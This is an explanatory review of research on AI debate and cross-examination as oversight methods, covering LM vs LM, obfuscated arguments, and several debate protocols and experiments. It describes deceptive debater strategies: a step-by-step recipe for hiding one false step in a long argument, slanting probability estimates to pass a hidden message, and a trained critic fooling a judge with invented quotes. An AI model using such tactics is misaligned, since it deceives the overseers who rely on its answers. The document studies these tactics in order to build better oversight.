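The genetic algorithm adapts to Leela's scores without any explanation of them. Leela evaluates each board from scratch, and a formula measures the contradiction. Cross-examination is more demanding because the examiner has to understand an answer in ordinary language, think of a question that might draw out a conflicting answer, and decide whether the two answers conflict.

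Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, tested this with language models in both roles. One model, the examinee, makes a factual claim. Another, the examiner, tries to find out whether it is true, without access to any reference material. Both can be the same model with different instructions. The examination has three stages:

1. The examiner reads the claim and writes a first set of questions, which the examinee answers.
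2. The examiner reads the answers and asks follow-up questions if it has any. This can continue for up to five turns.
3. The examiner decides whether the claim is correct. If it doesn't give a clear verdict, the claim counts as rejected.

In one example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who the wife of Zeus is, and whether Hera has anything to do with marriage. The examinee answers that Hymenaeus is the god of marriage and that Hera is the goddess of marriage and the wife of Zeus. The examiner asks a further question about Hymenaeus, then rejects the original claim.

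Cohen and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four collections: LAMA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. When GPT-3 examined its own answers, it detected between 64.6% and 69.9% of the false claims (recall), depending on the collection. Between 70.5% and 81.6% of the claims it rejected were false (precision). Asking GPT-3 whether it was sure detected only 17.9% to 22.7% of the false claims, with similar precision.

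Results were better when the researchers ran each examination three times and took a majority vote. With ChatGPT in both roles, this method caught 75.8% to 84.0% of the false claims, with a precision of 82.3% to 87.0%. All these models are several generations old, so the figures aren't estimates of how current models would perform.

Precision also doesn't show how often the examiner rejects a true claim. On LAMA, GPT-3 answered about 80% of the questions correctly, so 1,000 claims would include about 202 false ones. Examining each claim once would catch 141 of these and wrongly reject 38 true claims, or 5% of the true ones. On PopQA, where GPT-3 was right only 44% of the time, the same calculation gives 126 wrong rejections out of 439 true claims, or 29%. Yet precision was almost the same on both datasets (78.8% on LAMA and 75.5% on PopQA). Some of the wrong rejections may come from the rule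 for unclear verdicts, since the examiners reached no conclusion in 9% to 15% of examinations.

### Do the follow-up questions help?

The first set of questions depends only on the claim. The examiner adapts to the examinee's answers in the second stage, so removing that stage is the best test of adaptive questioning. Cohen and colleagues did this and reported a large drop in performance. The table shows GPT-3's results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number out of 100.

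| Questions from | Without follow-ups | With follow-ups, one examination | With follow-ups, vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 73.7 | 74.1 | 79.3 |
| TriviaQA | 71.1 | 72.1 | 77.2 |
| Natural Questions | 68.3 | 68.5 | 78.0 |
| PopQA | 68.3 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

The large drop is between the first and last columns of scores. Removing the follow-ups lowered scores by only 0.2 to 3.9 points compared with a single examination. When ChatGPT examined a small Llama model, the drop from removing them was 0.6 to 1.7 points.

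The fair comparison depends on whether the scores without follow-ups also came from a vote of three, which the paper doesn't specify. If they came from single examinations, most of the gain in the last column is due to voting. Follow-ups might still help by making the three examinations more varied, even if they add little to any one of them. The examinations differed because the examiner generated its follow-up questions with some randomness, so without follow-ups, voting might have made little difference.

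The first set of questions accounted for most of the detections. Without follow-ups, GPT-3 still caught 64.8% to 71.1% of the false claims, more than three times as many as when the researchers asked whether it was sure. The experiment lacks the most relevant comparison, a fixed set of consistency checks with the same number of questions.

A fixed test could have included some of the examiner's questions. Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations and found that about 60% contained a paraphrase of the original question. In about half, the examiner repeated or reworded one of its own earlier questions. Other questions depended more on the claim. To check whether Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, an examiner asked whether he was known for directing any films. Questions like this, about something that must be true if the claim is, appeared in 70% of GPT-3's correct detections and 87.5%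 of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT was also much more likely to break a claim into parts, which the researchers suggest may explain why it was the better examiner.

If good questions matter more than extra rounds, it makes sense to improve how the examiner writes them. Villa, Chang and colleagues tried this in *Cross-Examiner* (2025) for questions about a model's explanation of its own answer. Their tool first turns the original question and the explanation into short statements with a subject, a verb and an object. It then looks for patterns, such as two statements where the object of one is the subject of the other. A language model turns the best patterns into yes-or-no questions, each with the answer that would be consistent with the explanation.

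In an example, one guest at a charity dinner donates items for an auction and another hands out flyers, and the model has to decide who is giving. Its explanation includes the statement that the first guest's donation means giving items. The tool's question is whether donating items implies giving them, and the expected answer is yes.

Eight people rated the questions, and each question got three ratings. A question got full marks if it could reveal a contradiction and had the right expected answer. The best version of the tool earned full marks on 18 of 40 attempts (45.0%), compared with 23 of 60 (38.3%) for the best method that used only a language model. This difference is too small to rule out chance. The tool's clearer advantage was that it produced fewer bad questions. It failed to write any question in 30.0% of attempts, but a program can detect that, whereas a bad question looks much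 like a good one.

The experiment covered 20 explanations, all from one older model, Flan-UL2. Villa and colleagues measured the quality of the questions, not how many contradictions they exposed. The tool writes all its questions at once, so it adapts to the explanation but not to later answers. It also can't detect an explanation that contradicts the answer it is supposed to support, as in the charity dinner example, where the model reasoned that the guest with the auction items was giving and then chose the guest with the flyers.

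### Deliberate falsehoods and consistent mistakes

Most of the false claims in *LM vs LM* were honest mistakes. To get deliberately false claims, Cohen and colleagues told GPT-3 and ChatGPT to answer the same questions incorrectly, and then examined the answers. In a single examination, GPT-3 rejected between 65.7% (on LAMA) and 98.4% (on TriviaQA) of its own deliberate falsehoods, and ChatGPT rejected between 83.6% and 97.9%, depending on the collection. GPT-3 rejected only 64.6% of the honest mistakes on TriviaQA, which fits the idea that a lie is easier to expose than a mistake because a liar's other knowledge conflicts with what it says. On LAMA, however, GPT-3 rejected slightly more of the mistakes (69.9%) than of the deliberate falsehoods.

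These were also very poor lies. ChatGPT claimed that "Fontenay is located in the beautiful country of Antarctica", which an examiner could reject without asking anything. The researchers told the models to produce a false claim but don't describe telling them to defend it under questioning. An examinee that gave the right answer when asked again would have exposed itself. Because every claim in this set was false, the scores also don't measure how often the examiner wrongly rejected true claims, a common error for GPT-3 on some of the original questions.

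Newer examiners also miss some wrong answers that the examinee has instructions to defend, as the 2026 simulations by Zhang and colleagues showed.

The most informative failures in *LM vs LM* are those in which the examinee's answers were wrong but consistent with one another. In the examinations that the researchers read, the examinee gave at least one wrong answer in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, but in only about half of the cases where the examiner caught one. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in the failed cases the model may have learned a large set of mutually consistent false facts. The sample was small and contained equal numbers of successes and failures by design, so it doesn't show how common this is. These examinees were mistaken, not lying, but a liar with a complete story prepared would give the examiner the same difficulty.

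One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, or corners. When the examiner asked how many it has, the examinee again answered eight and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each. The examinee's answers are consistent with each other because they fit a cube. Paraphrasing the question would not expose the mistake if the model always described a cube.

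A better question would be how many faces the shape has. If the examinee answered eight, as the name "octahedron" implies, its answers would contradict each other. Eight vertices with three edges each make 12 edges, since every edge joins two vertices. Euler's formula requires the number of vertices minus edges plus faces to equal 2 for a solid of this kind, but these answers give 8 − 12 + 8 = 4. An examiner that didn't know the formula would have no reason to ask about the faces, and if it asked anyway, it would probably miss the contradiction.

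## What if the opponent cannot find or show the flaw?

In the debate about primes below one million, Bob wins because he can work out the true counts and tell which half of Alice's argument contains the error. In another debate, he might know that her conclusion is false, so both debaters know her argument has a fatal flaw, but neither can locate it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying, and they had no fix.

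Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. Alice claims that it has no factors, because there are none below some number X and none above X. She chooses X so that the two halves of this argument seem equally likely to be wrong. Bob knows that at least one half is wrong, but he can't reliably say which, because that would let him factor the number. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he picked in the same way, and after enough rounds the debate almost always ends on a range that contains no factors.

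Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would make debate fail in practice. Bob could explain to the judge that factors are very hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They worry more about dishonest arguments that look just like honest ones.

### How to hide one error

Their recipe for such an argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
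3. Argue that this claim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend each part in the same way.

An example from formal logic shows why this works. Alice wants to prove F, which is false. She picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false, so exactly one of her two claims is false. Which one it is depends on A. She then supports each claim with two more, using new statements B and C:

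| Alice's step | When it is false |
|---|---|
| B implies A | A is false and B is true |
| (B implies A) implies A | A is false and B is false |
| C implies (A implies F) | A is true and C is true |
| (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) | A is true and C is false |

One of the four steps is always false, and each has a 25% chance of being false. Every further round doubles the number of steps and halves that chance. After ten rounds, Alice has 1,024 steps, and each is 99.9% likely to be true.

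If the judge checks ten random steps of Alice's 1,024-step argument, which has one false step, the argument passes 99.0% of the time. An honest argument always passes, so a pass multiplies the odds that Alice is dishonest by only 0.99. The judge would have to check 973 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the false one.

Bob can't narrow down which step is false. If the judge asks him about any one step, he can honestly say only that it is 99.9% likely to be true, while Alice says it is certain. If errors in the steps were independent, an argument with these odds would still have a 37% chance of being sound. Alice's argument is unsound because exactly one step is false, but the judge sees only that Bob says 99.9% and Alice says 100%.

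The physics arguments had the same structure. In one, the dishonest answer, "It speeds up", was supposed to follow from answering "yes" to two subquestions, which rested on further subquestions. At the early branches, nobody could tell which half contained the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except by checking every subquestion. A reader noticed that in the problem about a ball on a string, the honest debater had doubted every part equally, like someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

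A judge can't recognize these dishonest arguments by their length, because honest ones are long too. One honest argument had about 30 subquestions when less than half of it was written out. At the points where it ended, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points (roughly 100% against 96%). To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, so it is unclear how well the flaws were hidden.

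### Why questioning a copy doesn't help

Cross-examination catches a debater who hasn't settled what a claim means, because isolated copies of that debater will give different answers. In this case, Alice can settle every detail in advance, so her copies agree with one another. They can't reveal the flaw because they don't know where it is either. Alice is lying about the conclusion, but she has good reason to believe almost every step. Barnes and Christiano therefore list cross-examination as a remedy for ambiguity, not for this problem.

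The proof that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the false step, so it doesn't cover opponents who can't. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only claims in the class MA, which are claims with a proof short enough to write down and check in full.

One reader suggested that Bob could start a debate about whether Alice's argument is of this deceptive kind. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but Bob's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and that experience is hard to turn into reasons a judge can check. Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments beforehand and quote from each other's. The reply was that this would work only if the arguments are short enough to write out.

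### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept that restriction and prove what it buys. Their protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and has a plan for reviewing the literature:

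1. Alice carries out the plan step by step. Where a step calls for human judgement, she states the probability that a person would say yes.
2. A random number turns her probability into a yes or no, and she continues from there. A copy of each debater supplies part of the number, so neither can control it.
3. Bob accepts the step or challenges it.
4. If he challenges it, the judge puts that one question to human raters and compares their answers with Alice's probability. Alice wins if the two are close enough. If Bob never issues a challenge, her final result stands.

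Suppose Alice leaves out a study and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges this and about 75% of the raters do find a flaw, Alice wins.

Bob can find a bad step because he can see the whole argument and evaluate each step separately. In the RSA example, Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which she could never finish. If her claim is true, an honest Alice wins at least 60% of the time whatever Bob does. If it is false, she wins at most 40% of the time against an honest Bob, even if she has unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap.

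The theorem covers only arguments that a person could check from beginning to end, given enough time. A contract or a literature review plausibly meets this condition, but an expert's trained intuition is much less likely to. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justified in being 90% confident without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could verify.

When people's answers are uncertain, the theorem also requires that small changes in them have a limited effect on the final result. If the probability of a "yes" changes by at most ε on every question, the probability of the final result must change by less than Kε. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all of its 1,000 clauses pass. If the probability that each clause passes drops from 100% to 99.9%, the probability that the contract passes drops from 100% to 37%, so K must be more than 630. The number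 of human judgements grows with K², so it would take less work to have someone read the contract. If people would always agree about each clause, this requirement no longer matters, and a fixed number of questions is enough.

The last assumption, that both debaters can predict human judgement very accurately, is the least realistic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that it may credit AI systems with too much power. Even with K = 1, the judge rejects a probability that differs from the raters' answers by 1/600, and needs about 20 million ratings of the challenged step to detect the difference. The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the argument, and a better proof might reduce it. But it is hard to see how any model could predict opinion on a disputed question to within a sixth of a percentage point. The raters must also be right on average, and the researchers leave open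 what happens when people make systematic mistakes.

### A correct verdict from slanted estimates

Because the judge tolerates small errors, a debater can slant its reports slightly and still win. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study how much a debater can gain from this. They prove that a slightly dishonest debater can win about as often as an honest one. Despite the title, they don't prove that the honest side loses.

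In their example, Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe, but she also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. In the mathematical version, she shifts every probability she reports in doubly efficient debate up or down by a small amount Δ, depending on which hidden message she wants to send. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is 150K rounded up, an honest Bob will almost never be able to challenge her successfully. If the underlying computation favours Alice 75% of the time, she still wins between 73.8% and 76.3% of debates.

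The information she passes on grows at least in proportion to Δ²T over T rounds, until the judge could work out most of the message. With K = 1, the slant has to stay below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. This is only a rough guide to the speed of the leak, because the theorem leaves out a constant factor and assumes that every step's outcome has a probability between 1% and 99%. Arguments in ordinary language may leak much faster, because a debater can choose which true evidence to present, which would mislead the judge without any dishonest statement.

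Holland and colleagues propose a second kind of challenge, in which Bob can object that Alice's reports have drifted in one direction over the last W rounds. An unslanted Alice still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a constant slant of 1/(d√W) or more wins at most one debate in 150. A window of 256 rounds is enough to catch a slant of 1/(16d). The judge has to do more work, and the guarantee covers only a constant slant. A debater who reversed the slant on a schedule might escape detection because the deviations would average out.

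### Betting on the estimates

Doubly efficient debate gives up much of debate's original appeal, which was that two debaters could settle a huge argument without writing it all out. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things the method needed. A month later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed one that allows the debaters to narrow the argument down again. Alice is the prover, who makes the argument, and Bob is the estimator, who only gives probabilities:

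1. Alice states an answer, and Bob says how likely he thinks it is to be true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks the claim into smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another. Alice gains points if these show that she was right about the direction of his error, and loses points if they show the opposite.
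4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with it.
5. A human judges the final claim, which settles the last bet in the same way.

Suppose Alice gives ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and adds that one of them must be false, so he can consistently give her conclusion a probability of zero. Alice now has to pick a claim and say how Bob is wrong about it. If she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

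$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

She gains nothing on average. In earlier protocols, Bob had to find the flaw in her argument, but here she has to find a flaw in his probabilities.

A dishonest Bob could say exactly the same about ten true claims. Alice would then win her bet, but she would gain only 0.1, even though Bob was completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol therefore requires arguments to be *stable*. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest ρ:

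$$\Pr(\text{claim } i \text{ is wrong}) \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i \;\Longrightarrow\; \Pr(\text{conclusion is wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

For ten claims that must all be true, ρ is 10. Now suppose Alice's conclusion needs a majority of studies to support it, and two thirds do. To overturn it, a quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to oppose it instead. So ρ is 4, whether there are 30 studies or 3,000.

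If Alice has a stable argument and knows the answer to every question in it, honesty earns her an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is now the number of levels in the argument. Bob can respond to any dishonest strategy in a way that reduces her average reward roughly in proportion to how often she is wrong. He needs more computation than Alice, but only by a limited factor. Bob's guarantee doesn't depend on stability, so the protocol remains safe with unstable arguments, but it rejects true unstable arguments as well as false ones. The guaranteed reward for honesty can be very small, which makes training slow. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it is 1/4,096.

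The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still get a particular one wrong. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. It builds this strategy by repeatedly comparing his probabilities with the correct answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find it some other way. The bound on his computation grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims per level, so it is least useful for large groups of claims, where stability should help most. For ten claims, the bound includes a factor of $2^{30}$, or about a billion, and for a review of 99 studies it is far too large to be useful.

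In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the definition of stability used in the main theorem. Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the original announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), but didn't think it should change people's views much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for this whole family of methods.

Stability is plausible when a conclusion rests on many overlapping pieces of evidence, as it often does in medicine or history. A mathematical proof is not stable, because a single bad step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could verify the mathematical parts while the debate handles the rest. Many safety claims are also fragile, because "this program contains no back door" is true only if every part of the program is clean. Alice could make such a claim more stable by adding overlapping tests, but only if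 no single test is decisive. She must also know whether every smaller claim is true, which is doubtful when her own reasons don't match any argument that people can follow.

### Checking at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) obtains stronger guarantees from a simpler game with the same restriction. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims, and if he is right, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate continues from there until it reaches a claim a human can judge.

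Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her, and that a majority is enough. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so a paper picked at random from them will be wrong at least a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 papers support her, one wrong paper would overturn the result. Bob would have to check all 50, so he objects instead and wins.

In general, each run of the debate catches a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho^{d}$. With three levels of such two-thirds majorities, that is 1 in 64, so 191 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. The full argument would contain 99³, or about 970,000, final claims. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses a run, whatever Bob does, so she has no reason to lie. This guarantee holds for every individual question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate.

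The two sides must agree in advance on a rule for how the smaller claims determine the conclusion, and people must be able to check that the rule is valid. A literature review can state such a rule, but most arguments in ordinary language don't, and debating which rule to use could be as hard as answering the original question. The human judgement at the end must also be correct.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgements and can't use any knowledge of how people reach them. To decide correctly 95% of the time whether 1,000 separate steps are all true, Bob and the judge together need at least 900 judgements, counting Bob's predictions of what a person would say. This confirms much of Barnes and Christiano's original worry. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second debater in *How to Avoid Debate*, but one version of their method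 requires a similar robustness to errors. The other assumes that the judgements have a special algebraic structure, which seems unlikely for human opinions.

In this protocol, Bob doesn't need to know which of Alice's claims are false. He only needs to understand how they fit together, and then he picks one at random. A Bob who could recognise suspicious claims might catch Alice sooner, but the theorem doesn't take that into account. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could get past the limit by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

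## What does a stronger opponent add?

An opponent can be stronger because it has a larger search budget, which lets it try more questions or arguments before choosing one, or because it is more skilled than the model it questions. In a debate, neither advantage helps much unless the judge can tell a good objection from a bad one.

A simple model shows how these quantities interact. Suppose an opponent makes $n$ attempts to find the flaw in a false answer, each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, and the judge accepts a real flaw with probability $u$. The chance of catching the false answer is

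$$\Pr(\text{caught}) = \big[1-(1-s)^n\big]\,u$$

With $s$ at 2% and $u$ at 60%, the opponent catches 17% of false answers in 16 attempts and 57% in 150. A more skilled opponent, with $s$ at 20%, catches 58% in 16 attempts, but no opponent can catch more than 60% with this judge.

A larger search can also make true answers look false. Suppose one in fifty bad objections would fool the judge, and the opponent can predict which ones. With 150 attempts per answer, it could find a convincing objection to 95% of true answers. The honest side might be able to rebut the objection, but whether the rebuttal succeeds again depends on the judge.

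Most of the experiments measure how often the judge picks the right answer, not how many contradictions the opponent finds. They therefore test whether the opponent can find a flaw and get the judge to recognise it.

### More attempts and more rounds

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. Over three rounds, one debater defended the correct answer and the other defended a wrong one. Both could quote the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. The comparison was "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who defends the wrong answer half the time.

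| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate added 28 percentage points for both kinds of judge, compared with no help. The models tested date from 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Each debater and adviser in this comparison wrote 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the one that seemed most persuasive, a method called best-of-N. When the researchers varied this search and other ways of improving the arguments, the judge became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as advisers did. Advisers defending wrong answers gained more from the search than those defending correct ones, and the judge had no second expert to contradict them.

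Newer results suggest that extra search by the critic may add little. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) also used best-of-N, as a low-compute substitute for training debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gould, Martin and colleagues found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but that optimising the critic's arguments improved it little further.

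More rounds of argument don't necessarily help either. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic said whether it agreed with another model's answer and why, and both then made further speeches. Removing those speeches made no measurable difference wherever debate had helped. The judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. Extra computing power for one side didn't replace the critic. On programming problems, two independent advisers did not close the gap between consultancy and debate.

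Kenton and colleagues found one case in which another round did help. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve maths problems and to criticise its own solutions, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. Letting the solver reply to the critic did not help with the normal judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. With the weakened judge, the solver's reply improved both the judge's verdicts and the solver's accuracy, which nearly matched the accuracy reached with the normal judge and no reply.

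For a fixed objective, the nearest equivalent of a larger search budget is more data. Extra questions make the estimate of average consistency more precise, although halving the random error takes four times as many questions. They also rule out features that fit the first few thousand questions by chance. But they can't rule out a feature that obeys the consistency rules on every question, such as one that represents the beliefs of a coherent person.

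### A more skilled opponent

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* compared human debaters with GPT-4, using the same kind of reading questions and human judges for both. The human debaters included members of a university debate team and argued much better than GPT-4, so the comparison roughly shows the effect of greater skill.

| Who argues | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
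| People | 74% | 84% |

When people, who were more skilled speakers, replaced GPT-4, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser, but neither change was statistically significant. With human speakers, judges were 84% accurate in debates and 74% accurate with a single adviser, a statistically significant difference.

Accuracy with a single adviser fell because people lied better than GPT-4. Human advisers defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 was lying than when it was defending the correct answer. GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it an unusually poor liar.

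Judges' mistakes in human debates give some reason to expect further improvement from more skilled debaters. In 46% of these mistakes, the honest debater didn't use important evidence that a more skilled debater might have found. In 52% of the mistakes with a human adviser, the judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, and a more skilled adviser would probably make this harder. But a more skilled liar would also make fewer mistakes in a debate, and the error analysis covers only debates that the honest side lost.

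Khan and colleagues measured skill more precisely with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They ran a tournament among 20 versions of four language models. Each version got one rating for defending correct answers, $E^C$, and another for defending wrong ones, $E^I$. If two copies of the same model debate, the predicted chance that the correct side wins is

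$$\Pr(\text{correct side wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(E^C-E^I)/400}}$$

An accuracy of 76% corresponds to an advantage of 200 points for the correct side. If both ratings rise by 300 points, the advantage is still 200 and the accuracy doesn't change. But in the tournament, models that were more persuasive overall had a larger gap between their two ratings, and debates between copies of them led to more accurate verdicts.

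The same formula applies when the two sides aren't equally skilled. If honesty adds 200 points to a side's rating, but the liar is 200 points more skilled than its opponent, the judge's accuracy falls to 50%. If the liar is 400 points more skilled, the honest side wins only 24% of the time. An opponent can therefore be weaker than the model it questions, but only by as much as the advantage honesty gives it with that judge.

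The advantage of honesty in these experiments also depends on the quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, the dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer is right, and the judge would have no way of knowing it was invented. Such a story would be a coherent falsehood, and a more skilled liar would make it more convincing.

A skilled opponent can notice that a claim about an octahedron's corners conflicts with a claim about its faces. A fixed objective catches this only if someone has already written a rule connecting the two. Adding rules helps it catch more contradictions, but the designer has to think of each rule and be able to check it. A fixed objective therefore doesn't automatically improve when the model does, as an opponent copied from the model would.

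### A judge who can use the objection

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. One copy of the debater solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and another acted as the critic. The judge could see the whole problem, so it had all the information the debaters had. The critic could support the answer if it found the answer correct.

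The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much debate improved the judge's score compared with a single adviser. The score (macro-F1) gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns, from a review of the judge's correct verdicts, show how often it had checked the answer itself.

| Debater and judge | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
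|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 61–67% | 25–53% |

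Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge treated the critic's objection as something to check. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers. The judges in those pairs also checked less once a critic was present, and often just summarised what the critic had said. The gap in problem-solving ability between critic and judge doesn't explain who gained. It was almost the same for gpt-oss (8.7 points) as for the larger Qwen pair (8.5 points), but only the Qwen judge benefited.

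This explanation is a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairs. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The successful judges also ended up within three points of the critic's own score. They had mostly adopted the critic's opinion, which works well when the critic's goal is to be right. The experiment doesn't show how the same judges would perform with a critic whose goal was to mislead them.

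Kenton and colleagues' critic had such an incentive, because it got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected the solution, even if the solution was correct. In early experiments without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic fooled the weakened judge with invented quotes and false claims that the solver had misread the question. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge in training unless the rules restrain them.

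They also tested whether knowing the truth is enough to convince the judge. They first used the correct answers to reward a model for classifying fixed solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this accurately. They then rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, and it improved slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. In terms of the simple model above, $s$ was high and $u$ was low, so a larger search for flaws would have achieved little.

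CCS has no judge. Its probe determines what counts as true, so the closest equivalent to a better judge is a larger probe. A larger probe can detect information that a linear probe would miss, but it can also represent more of the unwanted features that satisfy the consistency rules. A better judge avoids this problem if it can check the objection against evidence.

### People and weaker models as judges

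In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can change a judge's mind. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three turns of about 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

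About half of the human judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The table shows results for model judges that were given no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
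| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The title overstates the difference between people and models. GPT-5.2 improved, most of the others changed little, and only Gemma, a very small model, clearly got worse. All the models were also much more accurate than the people before the debate, probably because they had seen the facts in training. They therefore had less room to improve, and most were still more accurate than the people afterwards.

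The human result is also weaker than it looks. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. Random guessing would produce 53 or more correct answers about 9% of the time, so the final accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing. Because the group started below 50%, it could have improved even by answering at random. Still, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in a separate group that questioned a single adviser, so merely reading an argument wasn't enough to improve accuracy.

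The researchers also instructed the judge models to hold either a correct or a mistaken belief. Debate reinforced whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 held. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the correct belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the mistaken one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with the mistaken belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers also told the judges to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so the results may partly show which instruction each model followed.

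The Gemma result is the most worrying one for pairing a strong opponent with a weak judge. Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement in every debate, and Gemma still lost almost 25 points. Gemma had a true objection available each time but could not tell it from the equally fluent opposing argument. Making both debaters more skilled wouldn't obviously help such a judge.

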